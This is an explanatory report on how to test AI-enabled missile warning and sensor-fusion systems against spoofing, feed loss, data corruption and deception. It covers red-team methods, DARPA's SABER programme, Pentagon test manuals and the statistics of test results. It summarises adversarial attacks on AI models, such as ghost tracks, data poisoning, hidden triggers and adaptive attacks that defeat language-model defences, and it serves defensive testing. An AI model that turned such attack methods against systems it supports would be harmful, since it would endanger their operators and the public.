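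Simpson adds that one successful deception might permanently damage commanders' trust in their system. That is speculation, but testers can check it by running a crew through a successful deception and then a genuine attack. If the crew dismisses the alert for the genuine attack, the deception did more harm than the first result showed.

### Why a fixed test set overstates strength

Developers who know which attacks a test contains will tune the system to stop them. Suppose a test set contains ghost tracks that drift at 5 metres a second. A filter that rejects drift above 4 metres a second will score perfectly, but an opponent who learns of the filter will create ghost tracks that drift at 3 metres a second.

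Research on other kinds of AI suggests that the effect can be large. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that existing defences for image classifiers gave little protection against attacks they had not been designed for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither paper covered sensor fusion, where an attacker usually gets far fewer attempts and much less feedback. But both found a flaw in how people had tested the defences, and testing a warning system on a published list of spoofed tracks would repeat it.

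Testers can hide some kinds of attack from developers, as with sensor failures, but this helps only for a while. Each time developers see a score and adjust the system, they learn something about the hidden attacks, so testers have to keep adding new ones.

### Average results and worst results

The contest between designer and opponent is a game in which the designer moves first. The designer chooses a system, m, and the opponent then chooses an attack, a. Let S(m, a) be the percentage of missiles that the system tracks correctly under that attack. A conventional test reports the average over k listed attacks:

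average = (1/k) Σ S(m, aᵢ)

An opponent who knows the system will choose the attack that does the most damage among those it can afford. If A(B) is the set of attacks that cost no more than a budget B, the result that matters against this opponent is

worst = min S(m, a), over all a in A(B)

The following figures are invented, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Attack | Cost | System 1 | System 2 |
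|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered decoys | 1 | 96 | 88 |
| Lost feed | 1 | 95 | 87 |
| Slow drift | 2 | 94 | 86 |
| Replayed track | 2 | 95 | 85 |
| Decoy timed to coincide with a lost feed | 3 | 60 | 80 |
| **Average of all five** | | **88** | **85.2** |
| **Worst with a budget of 2** | | **94** | **85** |
| **Worst with a budget of 3** | | **60** | **80** |

System 1 has the better average, even though the list includes the attack that defeats it. It also has the better worst case against an opponent with a budget of 2. An opponent with a budget of 3 can combine two faults, which makes System 2 the safer choice by 20 points.

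Such reversals also occur in real data. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked defences for image classifiers at different attack strengths. On one standard set of images, changing the strength moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. On another, all ten defences moved by at least two places. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against attack strength instead of reporting a score at one strength. For a fusion system, attack strength could be the number of decoys, the length of an outage or the number of compromised nodes.

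Testers also have to search for the worst case, and a weak search makes a system look stronger than it is. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect either a good defence or a poor attack, and that testers cannot tell which from standard tests. They therefore run many attacks on each image and keep the one that succeeds with the smallest change. This can still overstate the system's strength, because an attack they didn't try might succeed with a smaller change.

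The smallest change that causes a failure is a useful test result. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) treats a failure as more severe if a smaller change produces it, and notes that a figure such as "90 per cent robust accuracy" gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack. A tester of a warning system might therefore report the smallest deception that changed an alert, and the recording on which it did so, alongside the average.

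The worst case is not always the right basis for a decision. Suppose the opponent finds the combined attack in the table with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. System 1 then tracks more missiles on average than System 2 if q is below about 30 per cent. A buyer who prefers System 2 assumes either that a capable opponent will find the combined attack or that a score of 60 would be intolerable even if unlikely. Both assumptions are reasonable for nuclear warning, but less so for harbour surveillance. The worst case is useful for comparing systems only if the opponent has a limited budget, because an opponent who controls every feed can defeat any system.

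### How a red team works

A red team starts by writing a threat model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to state the opponent's goals, resources and methods as specifically as possible, base them on intelligence about real opponents, and keep to them. For a warning system, a threat model might state that a country wants to delay confirmation of a real launch by three minutes, can present decoys and interrupt one feed, knows where the radars are but not how the software works, and gets one attempt. A threat model that said only "a sophisticated adversary attacks the system" would not help the team choose between attacks.

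The next step is to decide what the test team may know and touch. Security testers record this in rules of engagement, which they agree on with the system's owner before starting. The team sees the whole model in a white-box test, only its outputs in a black-box test, and something in between in a gray-box test. In a hidden-box test, the team usually can't query the system at all, which may be closest to the position of an opponent facing a secret warning network. Running the same threat model at several levels shows how much of the system's strength depends on secrecy. If an attack succeeds in 80 per cent of white-box runs but 10 per cent of hidden-box runs, one leaked document could undo much of the protection.

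Then the team attacks, studies the result and tries again. Like the cueing tests, this requires a simulator. Developers should not change the system during a round, or nobody will know which version a successful attack defeated. After the round, they can repair the system, and the team attacks the repaired version with both old and new methods.

Repeated attempts make a test result harder to interpret. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a team that makes 40 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An opponent with a single attempt has a 5 per cent chance, unless it can rehearse on a good copy of the system. The test report should therefore state whether the team ever succeeded, how many attempts it made, and how often its final method worked when repeated.

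Interpreting a test result also requires knowing how much effort went into it. An attack that two people found in a day without seeing the model is more alarming than one that took a large team six months with full access. Ten hours without a successful attack is weak evidence of safety. A useful log records staff hours, computing time, money, access level, failed attempts, and whether the defenders noticed the attacks.

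Finally, the team explains each weakness and its consequences, and the owner works on a repair. Sinha and colleagues stress that both sides are responsible for this stage. They also warn that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and suggest treating each one as a class of related weaknesses. If a fusion model accepts one false infrared signature, blocking that signature leaves the model vulnerable to others like it, and the owner may need a safeguard outside the model, such as a separate check against radar data.

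What a red team finds depends on its members' expertise. A review that Sinha and colleagues discuss covered 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No cyber team in those papers had exploited an AI component, and no AI team reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses. Either kind of team alone could miss an attack that enters through a message processor and takes effect in the fusion model.

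### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to develop this method for battlefield AI through a programme it launched in March 2025 with a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). DARPA explains in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model, so the results may not reflect the danger in combat.

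SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, and the first experiment uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. The red team receives no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors.

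According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the SABER experiments will cover white-, gray-, black- and hidden-box conditions and vary how stealthy the attacks are. The attacking team has to consider effects on several sensors. It can learn from one assessment to the next, but it does not exchange information with the defenders during the attacks. DARPA sets no limit on computing power but measures how much the team uses.

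The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that security work had focused too much on the model. An opponent can also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process. In slides for prospective contractors, Bastian (2025) describes the intended product as software that takes information about the target system and recommends attacks to a red team.

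DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with a formula that includes effort:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. The targets are improvements of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the baseline in successive experiments.

Suppose one attack halves a vehicle's speed, with T = 0.4 and C = 0.3, and another cuts it by 90 per cent, with T = 0.9 and C = 0.8. With equal weights, the first scores 2.5 and the second 1.7. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and T and C have 0.1 each, the first scores 2.1 and the second 4. The second set of weights suits missile warning better, because a country preparing a nuclear attack would be unlikely to reject a method because it is slow or expensive.

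A team could also meet the 40 per cent target without doing any more damage. If P stays at 0.5 while T and C both fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the equally weighted score rises from 1.43 to 2. Cheaper attacks do increase the danger, but a reader needs all three numbers to know what has changed.

Lockheed Martin's $4.7 million contract is dated 1 February 2026, according to the procurement site BidPulsar. BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule started in February, the first exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, and detailed results may never appear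 because much of the work is secret.

Even good results would apply only partly to warning systems. The ground vehicle probably combines cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and GPS, so it is a reasonable test of attacks on fusion. But it is scored on speed, and slowing down is not comparable to issuing a false nuclear warning. The access levels and the record of effort will be more useful to testers of warning systems than the percentages.

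### AI-driven threat models

A human red team is expensive and can take part in only a limited number of test runs. The Pentagon is also building software opponents through its Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity, which the operational test office, DOT&E, runs with the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the unit continued in fiscal year 2025 to develop AI-driven threat models for testing electronic warfare systems that also use AI. It researched 38 projects and produced 19 reports on subjects including threat models, adaptive test environments and performance measures.

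These tests need an opponent that reacts. Unlike a recorded jammer, a closed-loop threat model responds when an AI system changes its behaviour under jamming, so the tester can observe several rounds of move and countermove. TETRA delivered more than 50 closed-loop models in the year and reviewed the official description of threats that guides tests of the US missile defence system. DOT&E does not say how many of the models used AI.

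A software opponent is useful only if it resembles the real one. TETRA oversees validation, which estimates how much each substitute differs from the actual foreign system. That difference is easier to estimate for a captured radar than for an enemy's future tactics, and an AI-driven model may produce tactics that no real opponent would use.

A system and its test may also share the same errors, which is called a common-cause failure. Simpson notes that developers have to train systems on simulated wars, which reflect their own beliefs about the enemy. If the threat model used in testing comes from the same intelligence assessments as the training data, it will contain the same mistakes, and the system will pass despite them. One remedy is to commission a second threat model from analysts who have not seen those assessments, and compare the results.

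### China's work on misleading military AI

American testers have some public information about what a capable opponent might try. Defense One's 2025 article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* opens with an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground. One side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at what looked like enemy artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns or imitated signatures of troops and units, and the firing revealed the attackers' positions. When the organisers stopped the exercise, the attackers had lost more than half their fire units. The account comes from the winning commander and gives no details of the AI, so it shows what the Chinese military wants to practise but not how good its decoys are.

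Chinese military writers divide what they call counter-AI warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include false signatures and corrupted training examples. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its decisions. Attacks on computing power include physical and cyber attacks on data centres, and floods of signals that tie up processors. Earlier sections describe tests that correspond to the first two types. The third is another reason to test under heavy load, and to count dropped tracks as well as delays.

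The Chinese military also worries about its own systems. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills. In April 2025, the military's newspaper warned that commanders could come to depend on AI, and recommended exercises in which they practise overruling its bad advice.

Defense One describes growing concern about a "deception gap", in which the United States and its partners fall behind in these techniques. It recommends giving the opposing force AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. Both steps are sensible whether or not a gap exists. The evidence for a gap is limited. It consists largely of articles by Chinese military writers, a few exercises and companies' advertisements, none of which measure either side's ability. The article also acknowledges that American work on attacks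 on AI models and hidden triggers in them was already under way.

### The limits of a red team's imagination

A red team can use only the attacks it thinks of, and an opponent may think of others. The team may share the developers' training, employer and assumptions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the problem has become worse with AI. They write that red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking, but that AI red teams now concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. In missile warning, such a team might find many ways to fool the infrared classifier but never ask what happens when a feint distracts the crew.

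Automated search is one way to test against an opponent who adapts. Software can try thousands of combinations of decoys, outages and timings that no person would have the patience to test. It is good at finding combinations of known attacks that make the system fail, but people still decide which attacks it can combine.

Another approach is to have AI generate the opponent. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that AI can create opponents that adapt during a war game and expose young officers to more realistic situations. They also call for trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Their proposal concerns education, where officers may still learn something from an implausible opponent. In an acceptance test, someone has to check that the generated attack is physically possible before blaming the system for failing to stop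 it.

Testers can also start from a confirmed warning of an attack that isn't happening and work backwards to the false data that would produce it. They assume an opponent has already fooled the radar, then change the feeds freely, within physical limits, until the warning appears. This finds dangerous combinations of false data without anyone having to imagine how an opponent would create them, although it may also find some that no opponent could produce.

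Two independent teams can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about a third of all weaknesses. Its 10 findings then imply a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 18. If the teams think alike, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore come from a different background, and ideally include people who have operated the system and know how they would confuse it.

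## How a test campaign is designed and run

Testers can introduce any of the faults described in the earlier sections into a recorded log, or into a working radar with a crew at the screens. Replaying a log costs little, and testers can do it thousands of times. Using a radar and crew costs far more but shows whether a result holds for the real system. A test campaign usually starts with recorded logs, and testers then repeat the tests that gave the most worrying results on the radar with its crew.

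### From recorded logs to live exercises

Replay is the best way to find out which step of the fusion chain failed, because testers can change one input and keep everything else the same. Once someone has collected and labelled the recordings, each run needs only computing time. But a recording can't react to what the system does, so replay can't be used for the cueing tests described earlier. It also can't reproduce a large nuclear attack, because no recordings of one exist.

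A simulation can cover both cases because it generates new sensor data while the system runs. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says a simulator made an adequate test of the F-35 fighter possible, since open-air ranges could not reproduce dense enough threats. But a simulation contains only what its developers knew and chose to include. Before using one in an operational test, Pentagon staff have to verify it (check that the software does what its designers intended), validate it against real data, and accredit it (officially decide that it is good enough for a particular purpose).

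Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the system's real computers and software but feeds them simulated signals. It can reveal delays, overloads and mismatched message formats that a simulation on ordinary computers would miss. It doesn't test the antenna or the effects of weather, it can't run faster than real time, and it needs scarce equipment. It is also hard to set up. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2025 report, the Missile Defense Agency sometimes struggled to run its ground tests in real time as its models grew more complex. A rehearsal exposed many integration problems before the latest series of formal tests began.

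On a live range, real sensors track real objects. In June 2025 the agency tested a new long-range radar in Alaska against a target representing an intercontinental missile. The radar tracked the target and passed the data to the interceptor system, which simulated an intercept. Such a test uses real radar echoes and weather, but it covers only one missile on one path. DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. Security is a particular problem for deception tests, because an opponent who watches one may learn which tricks work.

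Exercises add the people who would use the system, so they can show whether a crew notices a frozen feed or questions a high-confidence false alert. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* notes that operational test conditions routinely reveal new weaknesses and failure modes. But crews' time is expensive, and crews soon learn the scenarios and usually know that no missile is coming.

Wars provide evidence that test ranges cannot. The Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems performed in real events in fiscal 2025, a year that included the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and DOT&E calls the analysis highly valuable for deciding what to add to tests. However, such data are unlabelled and do not always reach the testers. For example, DOT&E has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot batteries performed in defending Ukraine against Russian attacks.

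### A worked test plan

Suppose a team has to test a system that fuses data from infrared satellites and ground radars. The team chooses one example of spoofing, one of feed loss, one of corruption and one of deception, each at three strengths. All the figures are invented.

| Fault | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: ghost tracks added to one radar feed | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Feed loss: time without infrared data | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |
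| Corruption: error in one radar's timestamps | 1 second | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Deception: harmless rockets launched elsewhere as a feint | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Applying each of the four faults alone, at three strengths, gives 12 conditions. The faults form six pairs, each with nine combinations of strength, which adds 54. A clean condition with no faults brings the total to 67.

The team runs every condition on the same 40 simulated scenarios, 20 with an attack and 20 without, and repeats each scenario with the same 10 random seeds. A seed fixes the simulation's random choices, such as the scans in which a radar misses an object. Each condition takes 400 runs, so the plan's 67 conditions need 26,800. If each run lasts ten minutes, 100 computers can finish in less than two days.

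As in the spoofing tests, each faulty run uses the same random seed as a clean run so that the two can be compared. But if the software draws one extra random number to place a ghost, every later draw shifts and the two runs no longer share the same noise. The simulation therefore needs separate random number streams for each sensor and for the faults. The team should also run the clean condition twice, because some neural networks give slightly different outputs on identical inputs.

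Pairs matter because one fault can make another much worse. To measure this, the team compares the delay from both faults with the sum of the delays from each:

extra delay = T(both) − T(first) − T(second) + T(clean)

Suppose the system takes 60 seconds to confirm an attack on clean data, 65 with a ghost track, 80 with an outage and 130 with both. The ghost track alone adds 5 seconds and the outage alone adds 20, for a sum of 25. Both faults together add 70 seconds, so 45 of those seconds come from the combination.

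The plan leaves out combinations of three or four faults, which would raise the number of conditions to 256. If "none" counts as a fourth strength, a standard design from combinatorial testing covers every pairing of strengths in 16 conditions. One of these has no faults, 12 have three faults and three have all four. The team can use this design to find out quickly whether anything breaks, but then needs to test single faults and pairs to find out why.

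The full plan would take 186 days of continuous running on a single hardware rig. The team might instead run each scenario once under 12 faulty conditions and the clean one, which would take about 87 hours. It should choose perhaps eight of the 12 for the damage they did in simulation and the other four at random, in case the simulation was wrong about which faults matter. The team might then test two or three conditions on a live range, adding the faults to a copy of the radar's output, and another half a dozen with crews in an exercise. If clean runs on the hardware don't match clean runs in the simulation, the team has to fix the simulation before relying on its other results.

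### Measuring the results

CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect its performance in operations. For example, a small rise in position error is harmless if every alert still goes out on time. The team therefore needs to score alerts as well as tracks.

| Measure | How the team scores it | Limit in this example |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Share of runs without an attack that produce an alert | 0.5% |
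| Missed alerts | Share of runs with an attack that produce no alert within five minutes | 2% |
| Time to confirm | Average delay compared with the clean run | 30 seconds |
| Identity errors | Share of the time that a real object has the wrong label | 1% |
| Stated confidence | Gap between stated probability and the share of alerts that are right | 5 percentage points |
| Recovery | Time from the end of the fault until the picture matches the clean run and stays that way | 20 seconds |

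The average time to confirm a missile can fall when the system gets worse. Suppose the system confirms eight of ten missiles in 60 seconds each and the other two in 180, for an average of 84 seconds. If a fault then makes it miss the two slow ones, the average for the missiles it still confirms falls to 60 seconds. If the team counts each missed missile as the full five minutes, the average rises to 108 seconds, which correctly reflects the worse performance.

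To check whether alert scores stay calibrated under attack, the team groups alerts with similar scores. If only 60 of 100 alerts marked 90 per cent are real under spoofing, the scores are 30 points too high. Tracks need a similar check. For each one, the team calculates

e = (x̂ − x)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x̂ − x)

where x̂ is the estimated position, x is the true one and P is the uncertainty that the tracker reports. For a position in two dimensions, e should average about 2. An average of 8 would mean that the real errors are typically twice as large as the tracker claims.

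Testing at three strengths shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. The example table gives the percentage of missiles that each of two systems still tracks after an infrared outage.

| Length of outage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| 5 seconds | 96 | 98 |
| 30 seconds | 88 | 97 |
| 120 seconds | 75 | 31 |

A test that stopped at 30 seconds would favour System B. The team should add runs at 60 and 90 seconds to find when System B fails, since operators need to know how long they can trust its picture. A gradual decline also gives operators some warning.

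To measure recovery, testers need to let each scenario continue after the fault ends. A system may regain its normal accuracy within seconds but keep a false track or a wrong label for the rest of the run.

### Fixing the limits and isolating the data

The team should write down its pass/fail limits before the first run. The plan yields 402 results, one for each measure in each condition, and anyone who sees them before setting the limits can choose ones that the system passes. For example, a 34-second delay fails a 30-second limit, but if the team sets the limit after the run, the developers can argue that 35 seconds is reasonable. The limits should come from the mission, for instance from how many minutes a commander has left once radar detects the missile. If a limit turns out to be wrong, the team can change it, but the report should give the results under both the old and new limits.

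Test data need marking because a convincing false attack is dangerous outside the test. In 1979, a test scenario appeared on live warning displays in the United States. The model under test must not be able to detect the mark, since it could learn to ignore marked data, but any live system that receives the data by mistake must detect it easily. The mark can go in the outer part of each message. Software inside the test network then removes it just before the model reads the data, and gateways to live networks block any message that carries it. Because a single mark can fail, the test network should also have no connection that can send data to a live one. Any copy of live data should flow only into the test network.

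After the test, the team has to remove the false tracks from any archive that developers might use for training. Otherwise the next model may learn to treat them as real, or to recognise the particular false tracks used in this test.

### What US rules require

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies examined how the Air Force tests AI, including whether its test centre could evaluate such systems under realistic threats. The committee described the service as in the early stages of adopting modern AI. By January 2025, DOT&E had found that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI, cyber and electronic warfare, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). DOT&E expected its new test manuals to help.

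The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the testing of AI. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and explicitly includes the missile defence system. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and most of the fusion networks in earlier sections use this method. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It therefore doesn't apply to a language model that summarises intelligence reports for a warning crew, or to a model that has learned by trial and error where to point a radar.

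The manual separates the data that developers may see, which are used for training, tuning and ordinary tests, from an independent test set that they may not see. The independent set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. It should also grow over time, which reduces the risk that developers tune a system to known attacks. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic, and when and how often the developers retrain the model.

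The manual requires survivability testing to include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from a model. It recommends combinatorial testing and fuzz testing, in which software generates random and unexpected inputs. A third method, differential testing, compares similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers could apply it by running an old tracker and its replacement on the same logs. The manual also requires testers to assess whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour.

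These requirements are sensible, but they leave each programme to decide how strong an attack should be, how many faults to combine and what score counts as a pass. The manual's examples of measures include accuracy and response time, but not recovery time or whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A team could technically comply with the rule on evasion by running one weak attack. Whether it tests more thoroughly depends largely on who reviews its plan, which for the most important programmes is DOT&E.

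The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), the companion manual which the AI manual directs survivability testers to follow, took effect on the same day. It replaced separate memoranda on cyber vulnerability, cloud computing and electromagnetic effects, some dating from 1999. Combining these subjects suits a fusion system because an opponent might jam one feed and corrupt another at the same time.

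Both manuals are still in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows no change to either, and its newest entry is dated 10 July 2026. The manuals build on the general procedures in their parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

Developmental testing takes place earlier, while engineers are still building the system. For AI, the main guide is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, so the guidebook carries less authority than a manual. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and lists no replacement.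 The Department of Defense (2025) added a separate guidebook for autonomous systems in September.

In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's wider test policies. It found that the policies for most weapon spending largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. According to a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in August, the Pentagon had not carried out any of the recommendations by then.

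American allies have also issued rules on military AI, but these are more general and are not test manuals for warning systems. In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life, including its testing. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for testing and evaluation arrangements across the alliance. American tests can also cover allied equipment. In July 2025 a US Space Force command carried out a cooperative search of the early warning radar at RAF Fylingdales in England for weaknesses that an insider or someone nearby could exploit. The Missile Defense Agency's tests of a radar in Alaska and of its main command system also included adversarial assessments, in which testers play the attacker.

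### What missile defence tests still leave out

DOT&E's findings on missile defence are the best public evidence of how far practice falls short of these rules. Missile defence and missile warning share early warning radars, infrared satellites and the software that combines their data. But shooting down a missile is a different task from warning of one, and the findings cover the whole system rather than AI in particular.

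For fiscal 2025, DOT&E listed the same five main challenges as the year before, starting with the difficulty of making test threats realistic. Opponents have developed new missiles faster than American testers can build targets and computer models to represent them, a problem DOT&E has reported since fiscal 2021. Tests have also covered too few kinds of countermeasure and electronic attack, and too few raid sizes. The agency often designs a flight test to show that a new capability works, so the conditions may be easier than an opponent would make them.

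DOT&E recommends parametric threats, which are models whose features testers can vary step by step, like the strengths in the worked plan. With a parametric model, testers can find how much a missile has to differ from a known one before the system fails, whereas a model of one known missile only shows whether the system can handle that missile.

The second challenge is simulation. Independent experts have been accrediting the agency's models faster than before, but large gaps remain. For example, Patriot has no accredited model. The agency had also been developing a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and had not restored it a year later. DOT&E concludes that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. Live tests and hardware rigs can cover only a small part of a test matrix with thousands of runs,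 so the rest depends on this kind of simulation.

The third gap is in testing against cyber attack. The agency has tested individual radars and command systems, but nobody has rigorously tested the missile defence system as a whole against cyber attack in realistic conditions. The agency has struggled to run such tests at their planned scope because other tests overran, equipment was unavailable, or it sometimes decided late that a component couldn't be tested in its current state. Testing one radar can't show how its false messages would affect the fused picture, so this gap applies to the attacks through compromised nodes described earlier.

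The remaining challenges are coordination between weapons and the condition of the test ranges. DOT&E rejected the agency's master test plan in December 2024 because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Congress has since funded one new test ship in full and another in part, but they won't be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

According to DOT&E, the system has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That finding doesn't cover a large attack by an opponent that also spoofs sensors and cuts feeds.

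### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes his memorandum, which said that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. In a November speech, he defended the wider policy of speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because when thorough testing takes years, soldiers go without the system for that time.

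Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported another explanation for the cuts. Her unnamed sources said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the proposed national missile defence, were at least part of the reason.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. Its space and strategic area went from 14 posts to 3 and then back up to 9, and its cyber programme went from 10 to 5 to 9. The figures for May 2025 add up to only 89 of the 126 posts, so the earlier numbers for some areas may be too low. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff gave GAO several reasons for this, including finished tests and cancelled programmes, so the staffing cuts explain only some of the fall.

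The office also closed two directorates, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): one for networks, space and missile defence systems, and one for emerging technologies, strategic initiatives and policy. New units for cyber and space then grew faster than most of the office. Their growth may preserve some of the lost expertise, but staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They said the gaps included electronic warfare, the field that a reviewer of spoofing and jamming tests most needs to know.

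Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. It warns that weapons may reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it reported no case where this had happened.

DOT&E's list of missile defence tests shows that its oversight was already thin before the cuts. The office observed 3 of the 14 events from October 2024 to May 2025, and 2 of the 8 from June to September. The proportion hardly changed, but both events it observed in the later period were simulation runs, so it observed no live test of the system in those four months. The office also oversees tests by approving their plans, and it did so for half of the year's 22 events.

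### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon argued that opponents could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* An official told the magazine that the office had moved the reports to a restricted network.

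The concern is reasonable in principle, because the missile defence chapter shows which conditions the tests have left out, and software can now compare such details across thousands of pages. But the Project On Government Oversight found that the files were still on the same public website on 17 August for anyone who knew or could find their addresses. A foreign intelligence service could find them easily and had probably saved the old reports years ago, so the change mainly inconvenienced ordinary readers. DOT&E also puts its more sensitive findings on missile defence in a separate classified report, so the public version already leaves out much of what would help an attacker.

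According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports. Their letter cites a law that requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version with no distribution controls. POGO says a second law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and that the removal appears to break both laws.

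The office previously took its reports down after the attacks of September 2001 and put them back about eight years later, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*. If future reports appear only on the restricted network, outsiders will not be able to check whether the gaps in threats, simulation and cyber testing have closed.

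## What a test result can prove statistically

A test campaign produces counts, such as no missed attacks in 300 runs. Testers can use such a count to calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, but the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and typical of real use. An opponent's actions may violate either assumption.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, testers look for the value at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

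(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A system that fails in exactly 1 per cent of runs would still pass this test about one time in 20. Claiming a failure rate below one in ten thousand with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs.

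One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To support the same "below 1 per cent" claim, testers need about 470 runs if one fails and 630 if two do. They have to set the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the limit looks good enough no longer has 95 per cent confidence in it.

The worked plan in the previous section falls short by this standard. It allows false alerts in 0.5 per cent of attack-free runs but includes only 200 such runs per condition. Even with no false alerts, those runs would support only the claim that the false-alert rate is below 1.5 per cent. The plan can show that a system exceeds the limit, but showing that a system meets it would take 600 attack-free runs per condition.

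The hour is the natural unit for testing a system that watches live data. Showing that the system raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years.

### What an alert means

Even when a system has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alerts can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose an attack is under way in one hour in a million, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in one hour in ten thousand. Over 100 million hours, the system would detect an attack in 99 of the 100 hours with one, and it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

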